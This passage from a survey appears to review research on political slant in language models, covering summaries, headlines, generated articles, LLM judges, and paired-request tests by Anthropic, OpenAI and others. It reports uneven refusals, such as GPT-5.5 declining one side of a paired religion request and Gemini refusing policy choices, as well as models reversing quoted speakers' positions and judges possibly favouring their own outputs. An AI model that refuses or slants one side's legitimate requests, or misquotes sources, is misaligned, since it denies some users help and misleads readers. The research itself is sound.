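Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right-wing reports compared with GPT-4o mini, but only by 0.005 on this scale. The difference is statistically significant, but it equals 0.14 standard deviations and a reader would be unlikely to notice it. Cosine similarity is a crude measure of slant, since two texts can share nearly all their content and support opposite conclusions.

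The same four models also labelled other news articles as left, centre or right. On all five topics tested, GPT-4o mini's mistakes tilted furthest to the right and Gemini's furthest to the left. A left-leaning rater would tend to label articles as further right than they are, so these mistakes are consistent with GPT-4o mini's slightly more left-leaning summaries. This is only weak evidence that a model's slant can carry over from one task to another, because only four models were tested and the difference in their summaries was small.

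### Input with known political shares

A proportional summary gives each side the same share of space that it has in the input. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2024) tested whether nine small language models do this with sets of 20 political tweets, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were left-leaning. The models came from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families, which predate chat assistants. ChatGPT split any summary sentence that mixed opposing opinions, and a classifier then labelled each piece as left or right. The classifier was about 92 per cent accurate on tweets.

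Their measure of bias compares the input with the summary:

bias = (left share of input - right share of input) / 2 - (left share of summary - right share of summary) / 2

Because the two shares add up to one, the score equals the left share of the input minus the left share of the summary. A summary that is 60 per cent left, made from tweets that are 50 per cent left, scores -0.10. The published scores can therefore be converted back into percentages. The table shows the left-leaning share of the summaries, averaged over the nine models.

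| Left-leaning share of tweets | Before fine-tuning | After standard fine-tuning | After adapter tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51% | 64% | 53% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| 75% | 72% | 80% | 74% |

Before fine-tuning, the models' summaries came close to matching the political mix of the tweets when the tweets were balanced or mostly left-leaning. But when three quarters of the tweets were right-leaning, only about half of the summary was. Fine-tuning on tweet summaries about COVID-19 and politics moved the output further left for every mix of tweets.

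Adapter tuning, which adds small layers to a model and trains only those, produced less slant than standard fine-tuning in eight of the nine models when the tweets were balanced. The exception was the smallest T5, where the left-leaning share rose from 69 to 85 per cent. Training on just one of the two topics removed most of this advantage. Huang, Fayek and Zhang conclude that varied training material matters when only a few parameters change.

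The classifier may have inflated the left-leaning shares. It had no neutral option, so it had to label every bland sentence left or right, and summaries contain more bland sentences than angry tweets do. If it tended to label such sentences left-leaning, all the percentages in the table would be too high. This error could not easily explain the whole effect of fine-tuning, though, unless fine-tuning also made the summaries blander.

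Training a model to summarise can also change its stated opinions. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), fine-tuning a Gemma model on summarisation shifted its scores for nation, liberty and tradition on the 8Values questionnaire by 6 to 8 points, while its equality score hardly changed. Neither study measured both summaries and opinions, so it remains unknown whether the two are correlated.

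In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) applied the balanced-input test to news articles and newer models. They grouped articles by event and kept only events covered by left, centre and right outlets, as rated by AllSides. Thirteen models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families then combined the articles about each event into one summary. For the balanced test, each event had the same number of articles from each side, in random order. Judging by the published counts of articles per event, between 75 and about 90 of the 181 events qualified for this test.

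A classifier rated 37.5 to 65.6 per cent of the output as right-leaning, depending on the model, and 4.1 to 22.3 per cent as centrist. The average across the 13 models was 52 per cent right-leaning, 38 per cent left-leaning and 11 per cent centrist, whereas a proportional summary would have a third of each. All four Llama models and the three larger Gemma models produced clearly more right-leaning than left-leaning content.

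Only the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, leaned clearly left (54 per cent left-leaning content against 39 per cent right-leaning). Huang, Maab and Yamagishi describe the Qwen models up to 7 billion parameters as left-leaning, but the 3-billion version was almost even, and the 7-billion version had slightly more right-leaning content (48 per cent against 44). There were so few events that the margin of error on each share could be as high as 11 percentage points, if each summary counts as one observation.

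### Questionnaire scores for the same families

These results look very different from the models' stated opinions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that chat models averaged left of centre on three political questionnaires, in line with the other audits. The table compares the balanced-input results with published questionnaire results for the closest available version of each model. Economic scores are from the Political Compass Test, where negative numbers mean left-leaning.

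| Model that wrote the summaries | Left / centre / right share (%) | Questionnaire result | Version that took the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41 / 21 / 38 | Near zero, with answers close to random (Debevc and colleagues) | Same |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 / 18 / 55 | Economic score -2.73 (Debevc and colleagues) | Same |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 / 9 / 66 | About 70% of answers libertarian-left (Debevc and colleagues) | Same |
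| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 / 7 / 54 | Economic score -0.99 or -3.65, depending on the method (Sakhawat and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B, release may differ |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 5 / 56 | Economic score -4.24 (Sakhawat and colleagues) | Llama-3 70B, release may differ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27 / 22 / 51 | Economic score -3.97 (Sakhawat and colleagues) | Qwen3 235B, newer and larger |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama in the summary test, is not in the table. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) excluded it and three other models for refusing too often, giving unstable answers or tending to choose answers in a certain position.

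All five larger models in the table give left-leaning answers to the questionnaire, but their summaries had more right-leaning than left-leaning content. The best comparison is among the three Gemma models, because the versions match. The two larger ones leaned further left than the smallest on the questionnaire, but their summaries had much more right-leaning content, so the questionnaire would have been a misleading guide to which model's summaries leaned furthest left.

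Three models from one family are too few to establish a negative link between a model's stated opinions and the slant of its summaries. They are evidence against a simple positive link, but only if "right-leaning content" means what it appears to mean.

### Classifier errors, article order and reported speech

The main weakness of the balanced test is that it measures the input and the output differently. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi determine the political make-up of the input from ratings of its publishers, but they estimate the make-up of the output with a classifier trained on whole articles. If they ran the classifier on the original articles, it might also rate half of the content as right-leaning and only a tenth as centrist. In that case, the average summary would have added no slant.

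If this kind of error were the same for every model, it would not explain why the right-leaning share was 66 per cent for the largest Gemma and 39 per cent for the smallest Qwen. But the error may depend on style or length, which also differ between models.

Studies that rate summaries in other ways get very different results for the centre. Kennedy and colleagues had nine models write short summaries of single articles, using 1,000 articles split equally between left, centre and right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. When its label differed from the intended one, it was usually "centre", a label the classifier in the balanced test hardly ever gave. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, and the balanced test's classifier rated only 7 per cent of its output as centrist.

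The summaries differed in length and in the number of sources, so this is not a clean comparison of the two raters. Gemini's ratings are also imperfect, because it overused "centre" when it rated full articles and its agreement with the AllSides labels was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21). Still, the gap is wide enough to make the absolute shares in both studies doubtful. Xia and colleagues, who used a language model that they had checked against human judgements, also found that most ideologically neutral articles (94.7 per cent) received neutral summaries.

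The order of the articles is a much less likely explanation. Random order favours no side on average, so it can't produce a steady tilt to the right. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi also compared random order with versions that put the left, centre or right article first, and none of 195 statistical tests showed a significant difference. About ten of 195 independent tests should come out significant by chance, so the tests may have been too strict to detect small effects, but a large effect of order seems unlikely.

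Partisan material may simply be easier to extract. A plain fact in a centrist report often appears in the left-wing and right-wing reports too, so it can't be identified as centrist in the summary. Quotations and accusations stand out, and they come mostly from partisans. The high survival rate of neutral articles in the browser audit doesn't settle this, because each summary covered only one article and sources didn't compete.

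In one worked example, about the jailing of Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, reported speech also seems to affect the labels. The classifier labelled the input a third left, a third centre and a third right, but the summary 11 per cent left, 33 per cent centre and 56 per cent right. The right-leaning part reports that Trump's lawyer, Rudy Giuliani, suggested pardons and criticised the judge. Yet negative mentions of Giuliani rose from 7 to 50 per cent in the same summary, so it became harsher towards a prominent figure on the right even as its labels shifted right.

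"Right-leaning content" may therefore partly mean content about what people on the right said. If many of the events date from Trump's first term, as this one does, a summary that focused on the most powerful people in the story would score as right-leaning regardless of the model's opinions. Researchers could test this by swapping the parties in the source articles, as Elbouanani and colleagues did with politicians' names in single sentences.

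### Praise and criticism in browser summaries

Xia and colleagues rated each article and its summary in the same way, which avoids the mismatch between input and output. They found that the browsers mostly reduced slant. On average, 28.3 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 per cent of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary. The small difference came from Edge, which toned down 53 per cent of right-leaning articles but only 34 per cent of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference between the two.

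The results for the two parties were less even. The browsers made the summary more neutral for 41.2 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6 per cent of those unfavourable to them. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9 and 33.3 per cent. All three browsers showed this pattern, which people would expect from a model that scores as left-leaning on questionnaires.

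Whether summarising harms Republicans depends on the baseline, because the collection had 4,203 articles unfavourable to them and only 835 favourable ones. In an average browser, about 950 articles lost some of their criticism of Republicans and about 340 lost some of their praise. Favourable articles were more likely than unfavourable ones to lose slant, but the summaries as a whole were more favourable to Republicans than the articles were.

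Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference in rates may come from how the articles express their views. For example, favourable articles may praise a party with a few warm adjectives, which a summary can leave out, while unfavourable ones may report events that a summary has to include. A fairer comparison would match favourable and unfavourable articles by the strength and style of their language. Without that comparison, the audit can't show that the models behind the browsers treat the parties differently.

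### Prompts and other remedies

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi took one mid-sized model from each family and tried four prompts intended to reduce bias. One told the model to separate facts from opinions, and another described it as an unbiased assistant. A third gave step-by-step instructions for covering several viewpoints, and the fourth named each publisher and its political leaning.

The structured prompt worked most consistently, although its effects differed between models. The prompt that included the publishers' leanings improved neutrality of tone the most, but its summaries shared fewer words with their sources. For Llama 3.1 8B, a standard measure of word overlap fell from 0.375 to 0.337. With the bias prompts, the summaries also mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles, and their tone towards the main figures remained about as far from the articles' tone as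 before.

The researchers also had the largest model in each family compare the family's summaries and choose the fairest. For Llama, this made the space given to each side more equal. It changed little for Qwen and made most measures worse for Gemma.

One of the study's fairness measures can rate a plainly right-leaning summary as fairer than an entirely centrist one. It calculates how far a summary's shares of left, centre and right content are from those of its sources, and a smaller distance counts as fairer. A move from left to right counts as twice the distance of a move from left to centre. With balanced sources, an entirely centrist summary has a distance of 0.67, while one that is 15 per cent left, 20 per cent centre and 65 per cent right has a distance of 0.50. This ranking makes sense if fairness means passing on every side's views in proportion, but an editor who wants a neutral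 account would choose the centrist summary.

Kennedy and colleagues tested a prompt that asked directly for a centrist summary, and Gemini labelled 89 to 97 per cent of the results as centrist. But Gemini gave that label so readily that it is hard to know how much the instruction achieved. The measures used to judge the four bias prompts cover tone, balance and completeness, but not whether a summary leans left or right. The prompts may therefore have made the summaries more even without reducing the rightward tilt in the balanced test.

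## News articles and headlines written by models

A model's political opinions can affect its work more when it writes its own headline or article than when it summarises one, because it chooses the facts instead of being limited to those in an existing article. Most studies of model-written news don't ask the models for their opinions. In one that does, the model with the strongest preference for left-wing statements wrote almost as many right-leaning articles as left-leaning ones.

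### Headlines on policy issues

Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, had eleven open models, all now old, write news headlines. The models came from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Yi, Falcon, Solar, Mistral and Jais families. Each prompt asked for ten headlines about a topic without suggesting a side, and each model wrote 1,000 headlines on each of 14 topics. Ten topics were policy issues, such as immigration and the death penalty, and four were events, such as the war in Ukraine. The researchers measured stance only on the policy issues.

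To do this, they had each model write two further sets of headlines, one for and one against a position, such as "pro same-sex marriage" and "anti same-sex marriage". They turned every headline into a vector and compared each ordinary headline with the most similar one in each set:

stance = average over headlines of (similarity to nearest "pro" headline - similarity to nearest "anti" headline)

A headline with a similarity of 0.80 to its nearest "pro" headline and 0.57 to its nearest "anti" headline counts as 0.23 in this average, or 23 on the paper's percentage scale. A model counted as neutral on a topic if the two similarities did not differ significantly.

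Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and issue were neutral. The models generally leaned liberal on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform, and more conservative on immigration. Bang and colleagues also list reproductive rights among the issues on which the models leaned liberal, but five models leaned towards abortion rights, five leaned against them and one was neutral.

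Models from the same family could differ a lot. Llama 2 13B scored 23 in favour of same-sex marriage, while Llama 2 7B scored 3.3. Part of that gap may come from the comparison sets, because each model wrote its own and some may exaggerate more than others, as with the partisan summaries that Vijay and colleagues used. But the ordinary headlines also differed, with the 13B model referring to legalisation in 32 per cent of them and the 7B model in 15 per cent.

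A bigger problem is that the scores are not compared with scores for real news. Many of the published examples report actual events, such as Ireland's vote to legalise same-sex marriage. A news agency that reported each such vote without comment would probably score as supportive too. Consistent with this, a classifier trained to detect loaded language found less of it in headlines on same-sex marriage than on any other topic, although some of the strongest stances were on that issue.

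Jais, a model trained in Arabic and English, wrote several headlines falsely announcing that the United Arab Emirates had legalised same-sex marriage. The stance measure does not distinguish invented events like this from real ones. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for false content.

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) address the missing baseline in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*. Their collection includes 2,100 human-written articles and articles from nine models. They used trained classifiers and language models, not questionnaires, to measure political bias in the articles themselves.

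### The same stance in different frames

Two headlines can support the same side and still give readers a different impression. These two are from the same-sex marriage set:

- "Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Same-Sex Marriage Nationwide" (Llama 2 7B)
- "Gay Couples Share Stories of Love and Triumph After Same-Sex Marriage Legalized" (Mistral 7B)

The first headline is about a court and a point of law. The second is about couples and their feelings, and its wording is much warmer. Bang and colleagues call such differences *framing* and divide them into content (what a headline mentions) and style (how it is worded).

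The content analysis used GPT-3.5 to sort headlines into 15 general frames, such as economics, morality, and fairness and equality, and another program to extract the names of people, places and organisations. Llama 2 7B mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model, while Yi 34B mentioned it far less often. The style analysis used a classifier to rate whether each headline was positive, negative or neutral towards the things it named.

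Content and style are hard to separate completely. Llama 2 7B also wrote "Same-Sex Marriage Ban Struck Down in Another State", which reports a defeat for the ban but contains no loaded words. A classifier could reasonably rate it as negative towards the ban because of the event itself, and that rating would then look like a result of style.

A questionnaire measures only stance. Two models that strongly agree with same-sex marriage would get the same score even if, when writing about it, one always focused on courts and the other on couples. So even a perfectly reliable questionnaire would leave much of a model's framing unpredicted.

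Bang and colleagues did not measure the models' stated opinions, so their study offers no direct issue-by-issue comparison between those opinions and the headlines. A rough comparison is possible for Llama 2 13B, using its answers to the policy statements in Ceron and colleagues' study. Its answers leaned left on the environment, and its headlines leaned strongly towards action on climate change. Its answers leaned right on law and order, but its headlines leaned slightly against the death penalty. It took no clear position on restricting migration, yet its headlines leaned against immigration, with a score of 14.

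The opinions and headlines therefore agree on one issue out of three. This is weak evidence because law and order covers much more than the death penalty, and because the statements came from European voting advice applications while the headlines were mostly about the United States. Ordinary immigration news also often covers border controls and deportations, so a model could write headlines that resemble the "anti" set without being hostile to immigrants.

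### Articles written from ten interviews

*Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) measured both the stated opinions of seven models and the slant of full articles they wrote. It used 31 topics, from abortion to universal basic income, with matched left-wing and right-wing statements on each.

In the opinion test, each model chose between a left-wing and a right-wing statement 1,116 times. A third of the prompts asked which statement the model agreed with, a third which was more persuasive, and a third which it would vote for. The two statements appeared in random order.

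The models wrote articles from sets of ten short interviews with invented people. In each set, one, three, five, seven or nine of the ten people were left-wing. The speakers stated their positions bluntly in half of the sets ("I strongly oppose abortion") and only hinted at them in the other half. Each model wrote five articles from each set, which made 1,550 articles per model and 10,850 in total.

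GPT-4o then scored every article. A left-wing headline and a left-wing conclusion each counted -2, and an accurate quotation from a left-wing speaker counted -1. The right-wing equivalents counted +2 and +1. Quoting a right-wing speaker as saying something left-wing counted -3, and the reverse counted +3. An article with a total below zero was left-leaning, and one above zero was right-leaning.

| Model | Left-wing statement chosen | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles | Difference (points) |
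|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49.4% | 47.3% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 49.0% | 46.0% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 95% | 62.1% | 34.8% | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 48.6% | 46.5% | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 51.5% | 37.4% | 14.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73% | 47.6% | 41.2% | 6.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 51.3% | 44.8% | 6.5 |

All seven models wrote more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, and six of them clearly preferred left-wing statements. But the strength of a model's preference predicts very little about its articles. The correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.13, and the rank correlation is about -0.4. With only seven models, neither is close to statistically significant.

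The two 32-billion-parameter models offer the clearest comparison, because DeepSeek made its version by training a Qwen model further. They chose left-wing statements almost equally often, but one model's articles tilted left by 27 points and the other's by 2. Mistral Small showed no overall preference between the statements, but its articles tilted further left than GPT-4o's. Its answers were also the least stable of the seven models', so its 49 per cent may be a poor measure of its opinions.

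GPT-4o chose the right-wing statement only about 2 per cent of the time, or in roughly 22 of 1,116 choices. Each of the 31 topics had 36 choices, so it can have favoured the right on at most one. But right-leaning articles outnumbered left-leaning ones on 16 topics. Its articles therefore leaned the same way as its stated opinions on at most 16 topics, about as many as chance would give.

### What the interview design can detect

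The design pulls every model towards an even split. A model that always sided with the majority of interviewees would write equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles from the lopsided sets, whatever its opinions. Yoo and Shin therefore also looked at articles that went against the majority. They took the share of left-leaning articles when left-wing speakers were the minority and subtracted the share of right-leaning articles when right-wing speakers were the minority.

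The result was +25 points for DeepSeek's model, +16 for GPT-3.5, about 4 or less for the Qwen models, and -1 for GPT-4o. Some models will evidently take a left-wing position against most of their sources, but GPT-4o and the Qwen models showed little sign of this despite their strong preferences.

This result is more surprising given the prompt, which told the model that it was a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage", that it held a personal stance, and that it could leave out interviews to support that stance. If strong stated opinions affect a model's news writing at all, the effect should appear under these instructions. But because the prompt invited slant, the articles are a poor guide to how far a model would slant an ordinary news report.

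The prompt also weakens two of the study's other conclusions. Yoo and Shin treat all seven models as biased because none of them wrote equal numbers of left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning articles. But a model told not to be neutral would fail this test even if it wrote as many left-leaning articles as right-leaning ones. For GPT-4o and the two Qwen models, the difference between the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles is small enough to be due to chance.

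They also conclude that neutral articles are rare even when the interviews are evenly split, making up 11 per cent on average. An article counted as neutral only if its points added up to exactly zero, so one with a neutral headline, a neutral conclusion, two left-wing quotations and one right-wing quotation would count as left-leaning.

### Reversed quotations and the choice of sources

Between 33 and 38 per cent of the quotations reversed the speaker's position, according to GPT-4o's scoring. In DeepSeek's model, two thirds of the reversals gave a right-wing speaker a left-wing position. For GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model, reversals in the two directions were about equally common.

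The prompt may have caused many of these reversals. It required direct quotations to be verbatim but also allowed the model to "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements to fit your stance", and a model could easily break the first instruction by following the second. A newsroom prompt would not normally allow this, so reversals could be much rarer in real use.

Reversals also have a large effect on the article scores, because each one counts three times as much as an accurate quotation. For DeepSeek's model, they accounted for about three quarters of the total leftward shift from quotations. If GPT-4o tended to misread right-wing quotations as left-wing ones, the article results would be wrong as well.

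In real use, a model with web search may also choose its own sources. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (2025) found in experiments that language models cited left-leaning sources notably more often than traditional search systems did. The models favoured outlets known to be left-leaning rather than left-leaning content as such. This suggests that they didn't choose sources because they agreed with the arguments, so a questionnaire about policy might not predict this preference.

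### Recognising slant and writing it

Kennedy and colleagues tested how well their nine models could recognise slant and how well they could avoid it. The models first labelled 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The articles were split equally between the three, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The models then wrote summaries in faithful, centrist, left-wing and right-wing versions, which Gemini 3 Pro judged.

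| Model | Articles labelled correctly | "Left" summaries judged left | "Right" summaries judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.0% | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 24.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 39.6% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Phi 4 mini | 35.4% | 17.4% | 9.9% |
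| Ministral 3 14B | 33.5% | 72.4% | 17.0% |

Recognising slant and producing it on request seem to be partly separate abilities. Ministral labelled articles no better than chance, but nearly three quarters of the summaries it was asked to slant left came across as left-wing. Grok ranked only fourth at labelling but was by far the best at writing for either side.

There is also no sign that recognising slant helps a model avoid it. GPT-5 was much better than Ministral at labelling slant, but when asked for a centrist summary, GPT-5 succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time and Ministral 93.5 per cent. Gemini judged the summaries and readily called them centrist, which could be hiding a difference between the two models.

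The faithful summaries are even less informative. When Gemini labelled the five commercial models' summaries, its label matched the original article's label 41 to 44 per cent of the time. But when Gemini labelled the full articles, it matched only 47 per cent of the time, so a summary that preserved an article's slant perfectly would probably not score much higher.

Kennedy and colleagues attribute the drift towards the centre largely to safety training. This is possible, but they did not compare versions of the same model with different safety training. They also did not measure the stated opinions of any of the nine models, so they had no questionnaire scores to compare with the models' writing.

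### Language models as judges of slant

Every model in the table had more success with "left" summaries than with "right" ones. The models may be worse at writing right-wing summaries, but a biased judge could produce the same pattern. Sakhawat and colleagues found that nearly all of their 26 models rated news articles as further left than the reference labels. A judge with that bias would recognise left-wing summaries easily and mistake some right-wing ones for centrist. Human ratings of the same summaries could help distinguish between these explanations, but Kennedy and colleagues did not collect any.

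Checks against human ratings can also be misleading. Yoo and Shin compared GPT-4o's ratings of 150 articles with those of two people and found almost perfect agreement, with a kappa of 0.98 for overall slant. All 150 articles were about immigration, came from one Qwen model and used blunt statements. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well GPT-4o would match human ratings on the other 30 topics or for interviews that only hint at a position.

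The published scoring prompt raises a more serious doubt, because it lists the article's human-assigned "ground-truth" political bias among the information given to the judge. If the researchers included that label during the check, the prompt gave GPT-4o the answer it was supposed to reach independently.

GPT-4o was also one of the seven models it scored, and Gemini 3 Pro was one of the nine it scored. A judge may rate its own way of presenting an issue as more neutral than another model's, and neither study used a second judge to check for this. Having two unrelated models score every article would show whether the ranking depends on the judge.

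*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) used a majority vote of three GPT models to decide whether a text was framed to support a particular view. Voting can reduce random mistakes, but if the models learned the same associations in training, they will often make the same mistake, and the vote will not correct it.

A model judging slant can also respond to a newspaper's name instead of the text. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* found that models struggled to infer slant from news content but recognised an outlet's leaning almost perfectly from its name. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that outlet names affected both slant prediction and news summaries. Anyone who uses a model to compare generated articles with a newspaper's own text should therefore first remove the newspaper's name and any phrases that identify it.

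A judge that recognises slant accurately may still be wrong about how readers will react to it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) describes two experiments in which a language model rewrote liberal headlines to make conservative readers trust them more. In the first, the rewriting clearly affected readers simulated by six OpenAI models but had no effect on real readers. In the second, all six models predicted that the rewriting would work better on people who identified strongly with their political group, but real readers did not show that pattern. Real readers did react better when the rewriting changed a headline's ideological framing and not just its wording.

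## Paired requests from left and right

A questionnaire reveals little about an assistant that won't answer it. Such an assistant can look neutral and still give one side better help with its essays. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company trains its models to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between US policy proposals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so many of the closest choices that the researchers left it out of the results. They counted each refusal by Claude Opus 4.7 as an even split between the two policies, which tends to pull a model's score towards the centre.

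A *paired-request test* directly measures whether a model helps one political side more than the other. Researchers ask for the same piece of work on opposite sides of an issue, such as an essay for a carbon tax and an essay against it, and compare the two outputs. They check whether the model refuses one side, writes less for it, adds more caveats or describes it in colder terms. Each output is the baseline for the other, so researchers don't have to define a neutral essay. But the two requests have to be equivalent, and people can disagree about whether they are.

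### Two answers about religion

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, make the same request about two counterpart subjects, one they associate with the left and one with the right. In one published example, GPT-5.5 criticises Islam (coded as left) and Christianity (coded as right).

The answer about Islam starts by declining to help with "a blanket attack" and then makes five short points, on subjects such as blasphemy laws and sectarian hostility. The answer about Christianity starts by offering "a strong critique" and lists ten kinds of harm, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to resistance to science. The two answers therefore differ in refusal and depth. They differ less in hedging, since the first adds that Muslims hold widely varying beliefs and the second that Christianity inspired abolitionists. Less obviously, they also differ in framing, because the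 first blames "patriarchal interpretations" of religious texts for restrictions on women, while the second blames Christianity itself for reinforcing male authority.

GPT-5.5 clearly treats the two requests unequally, but this doesn't show which answer is better. The model could become consistent by criticising Islam more freely or Christianity more cautiously. The cause may also be something other than party politics. A model that had learned to avoid attacks on minorities would treat the two requests differently too, and a questionnaire about taxes and abortion would not reveal that.

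### The developers' own tests

Anthropic published a paired-request test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers address the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and it scored refusals and mentions of opposing views separately.

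Even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. The test conditions may have favoured Claude, because it ran with its usual system prompt (standing instructions given before every conversation), which included an instruction to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

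As a second grader, GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92 per cent of the pairs checked, whereas human graders in a similar evaluation agreed on 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader treats evasion.

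OpenAI's test, from October 2025, uses about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 rates each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero.

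The grader scores one answer at a time, so it can't detect when the other side receives a warmer or more detailed one. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones. But the paired questions differ in more than their political slant. In the pair about the US border, the user accuses the government of racism in the liberal version and asks why it doesn't use the military in the conservative one. These differences in wording could explain at least part of the difference in bias.

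OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) searched real chats for *IssueBench* and found that at least 1.8 per cent of opening prompts were about political issues. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, 0.01 per cent of all answers would equal roughly one in 180 political answers.

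Each company chose its own definition of bias, its own prompts and its own model as the main grader. OpenAI identified its five faults from the behaviour of its own models and tested no others. Anthropic tests for the quality it trains Claude to have. Fortune (2025) noted that it published the results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". In Anthropic's favour, it released its prompts and grading instructions, and two competitors scored above its own models.

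Another way to measure slant is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. This method avoids relying on a developer's definition of slant, but users' ratings depend on their own politics.

### Covert slant in 2026 models

Phan and colleagues say a model shows *covert political bias* when it treats counterpart subjects unevenly without openly taking a position. They list 38 techniques, such as choosing loaded words, leaving out context and demanding more proof from one side.

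Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. In five different phrasings, they ask the model to say how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is. This makes 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 then judges the answers in two ways:

- For *sentiment consistency*, it reads both answers together and looks for no bias, slight bias or frequent bias in how they treat the two subjects.
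- For *helpfulness consistency*, it reads each answer separately and rates it as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

Both scores are averages, expressed as percentages. Despite its name, helpfulness consistency measures how helpful the answers are, not how equally the model helps each side. A model that always helped the left and never the right would score 50 per cent, as would one that half-helped everyone.

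Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test on several models and calculated a policy score from the models' choices between policy proposals. On this scale, Joe Biden scores -9.4 and the Republican Mitt Romney +9.5. The table shows the results, with a dash where they give no figure.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's test | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
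| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | -5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | -8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | +3.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | -8.1 |
| Qwen3 14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | -5.0 |

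The policy score measures stated opinions, so the table allows a small check of whether they predict uneven help. Grok 4.3 is the closest of the four untrained models to the political centre, so anyone choosing the most even-handed one by policy score would have picked it. But it did worst on Anthropic's test and had the lowest sentiment consistency of the seven commercial models. GPT-5.5 and the untrained Qwen model have almost the same policy score, yet their sentiment consistency differs by 17 points. Four untrained models are too few for a correlation, and the test and consistency scores show how uneven a model is but not which side it favours.

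The leading commercial models score about 90 per cent on Anthropic's test but only about 40 per cent on sentiment consistency. Anthropic's test mainly checks whether a model gives both sides comparable help, while Phan and colleagues' judge checks for 38 kinds of difference between answers about different subjects. Two long answers will nearly always differ in some way. Anthropic itself notes that models are less likely to pass as a test adds more dimensions, so neither percentage is the true rate of slant.

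The subjects in a pair are not always equivalent either. One pair matches systemic racism with rugged individualism. A model that argued that rugged individualism is good, but refused to argue the same for systemic racism, could lose points for a refusal that most people would want.

The ranking of the commercial models also depends on the judge. Phan and colleagues rescored six of them with three other judges. On the average of the two consistency scores, GPT-5.5 came first among the commercial models when it judged itself and fourth under each of the other judges. The trained Qwen model came first overall under all four judges, so that result is much more reliable.

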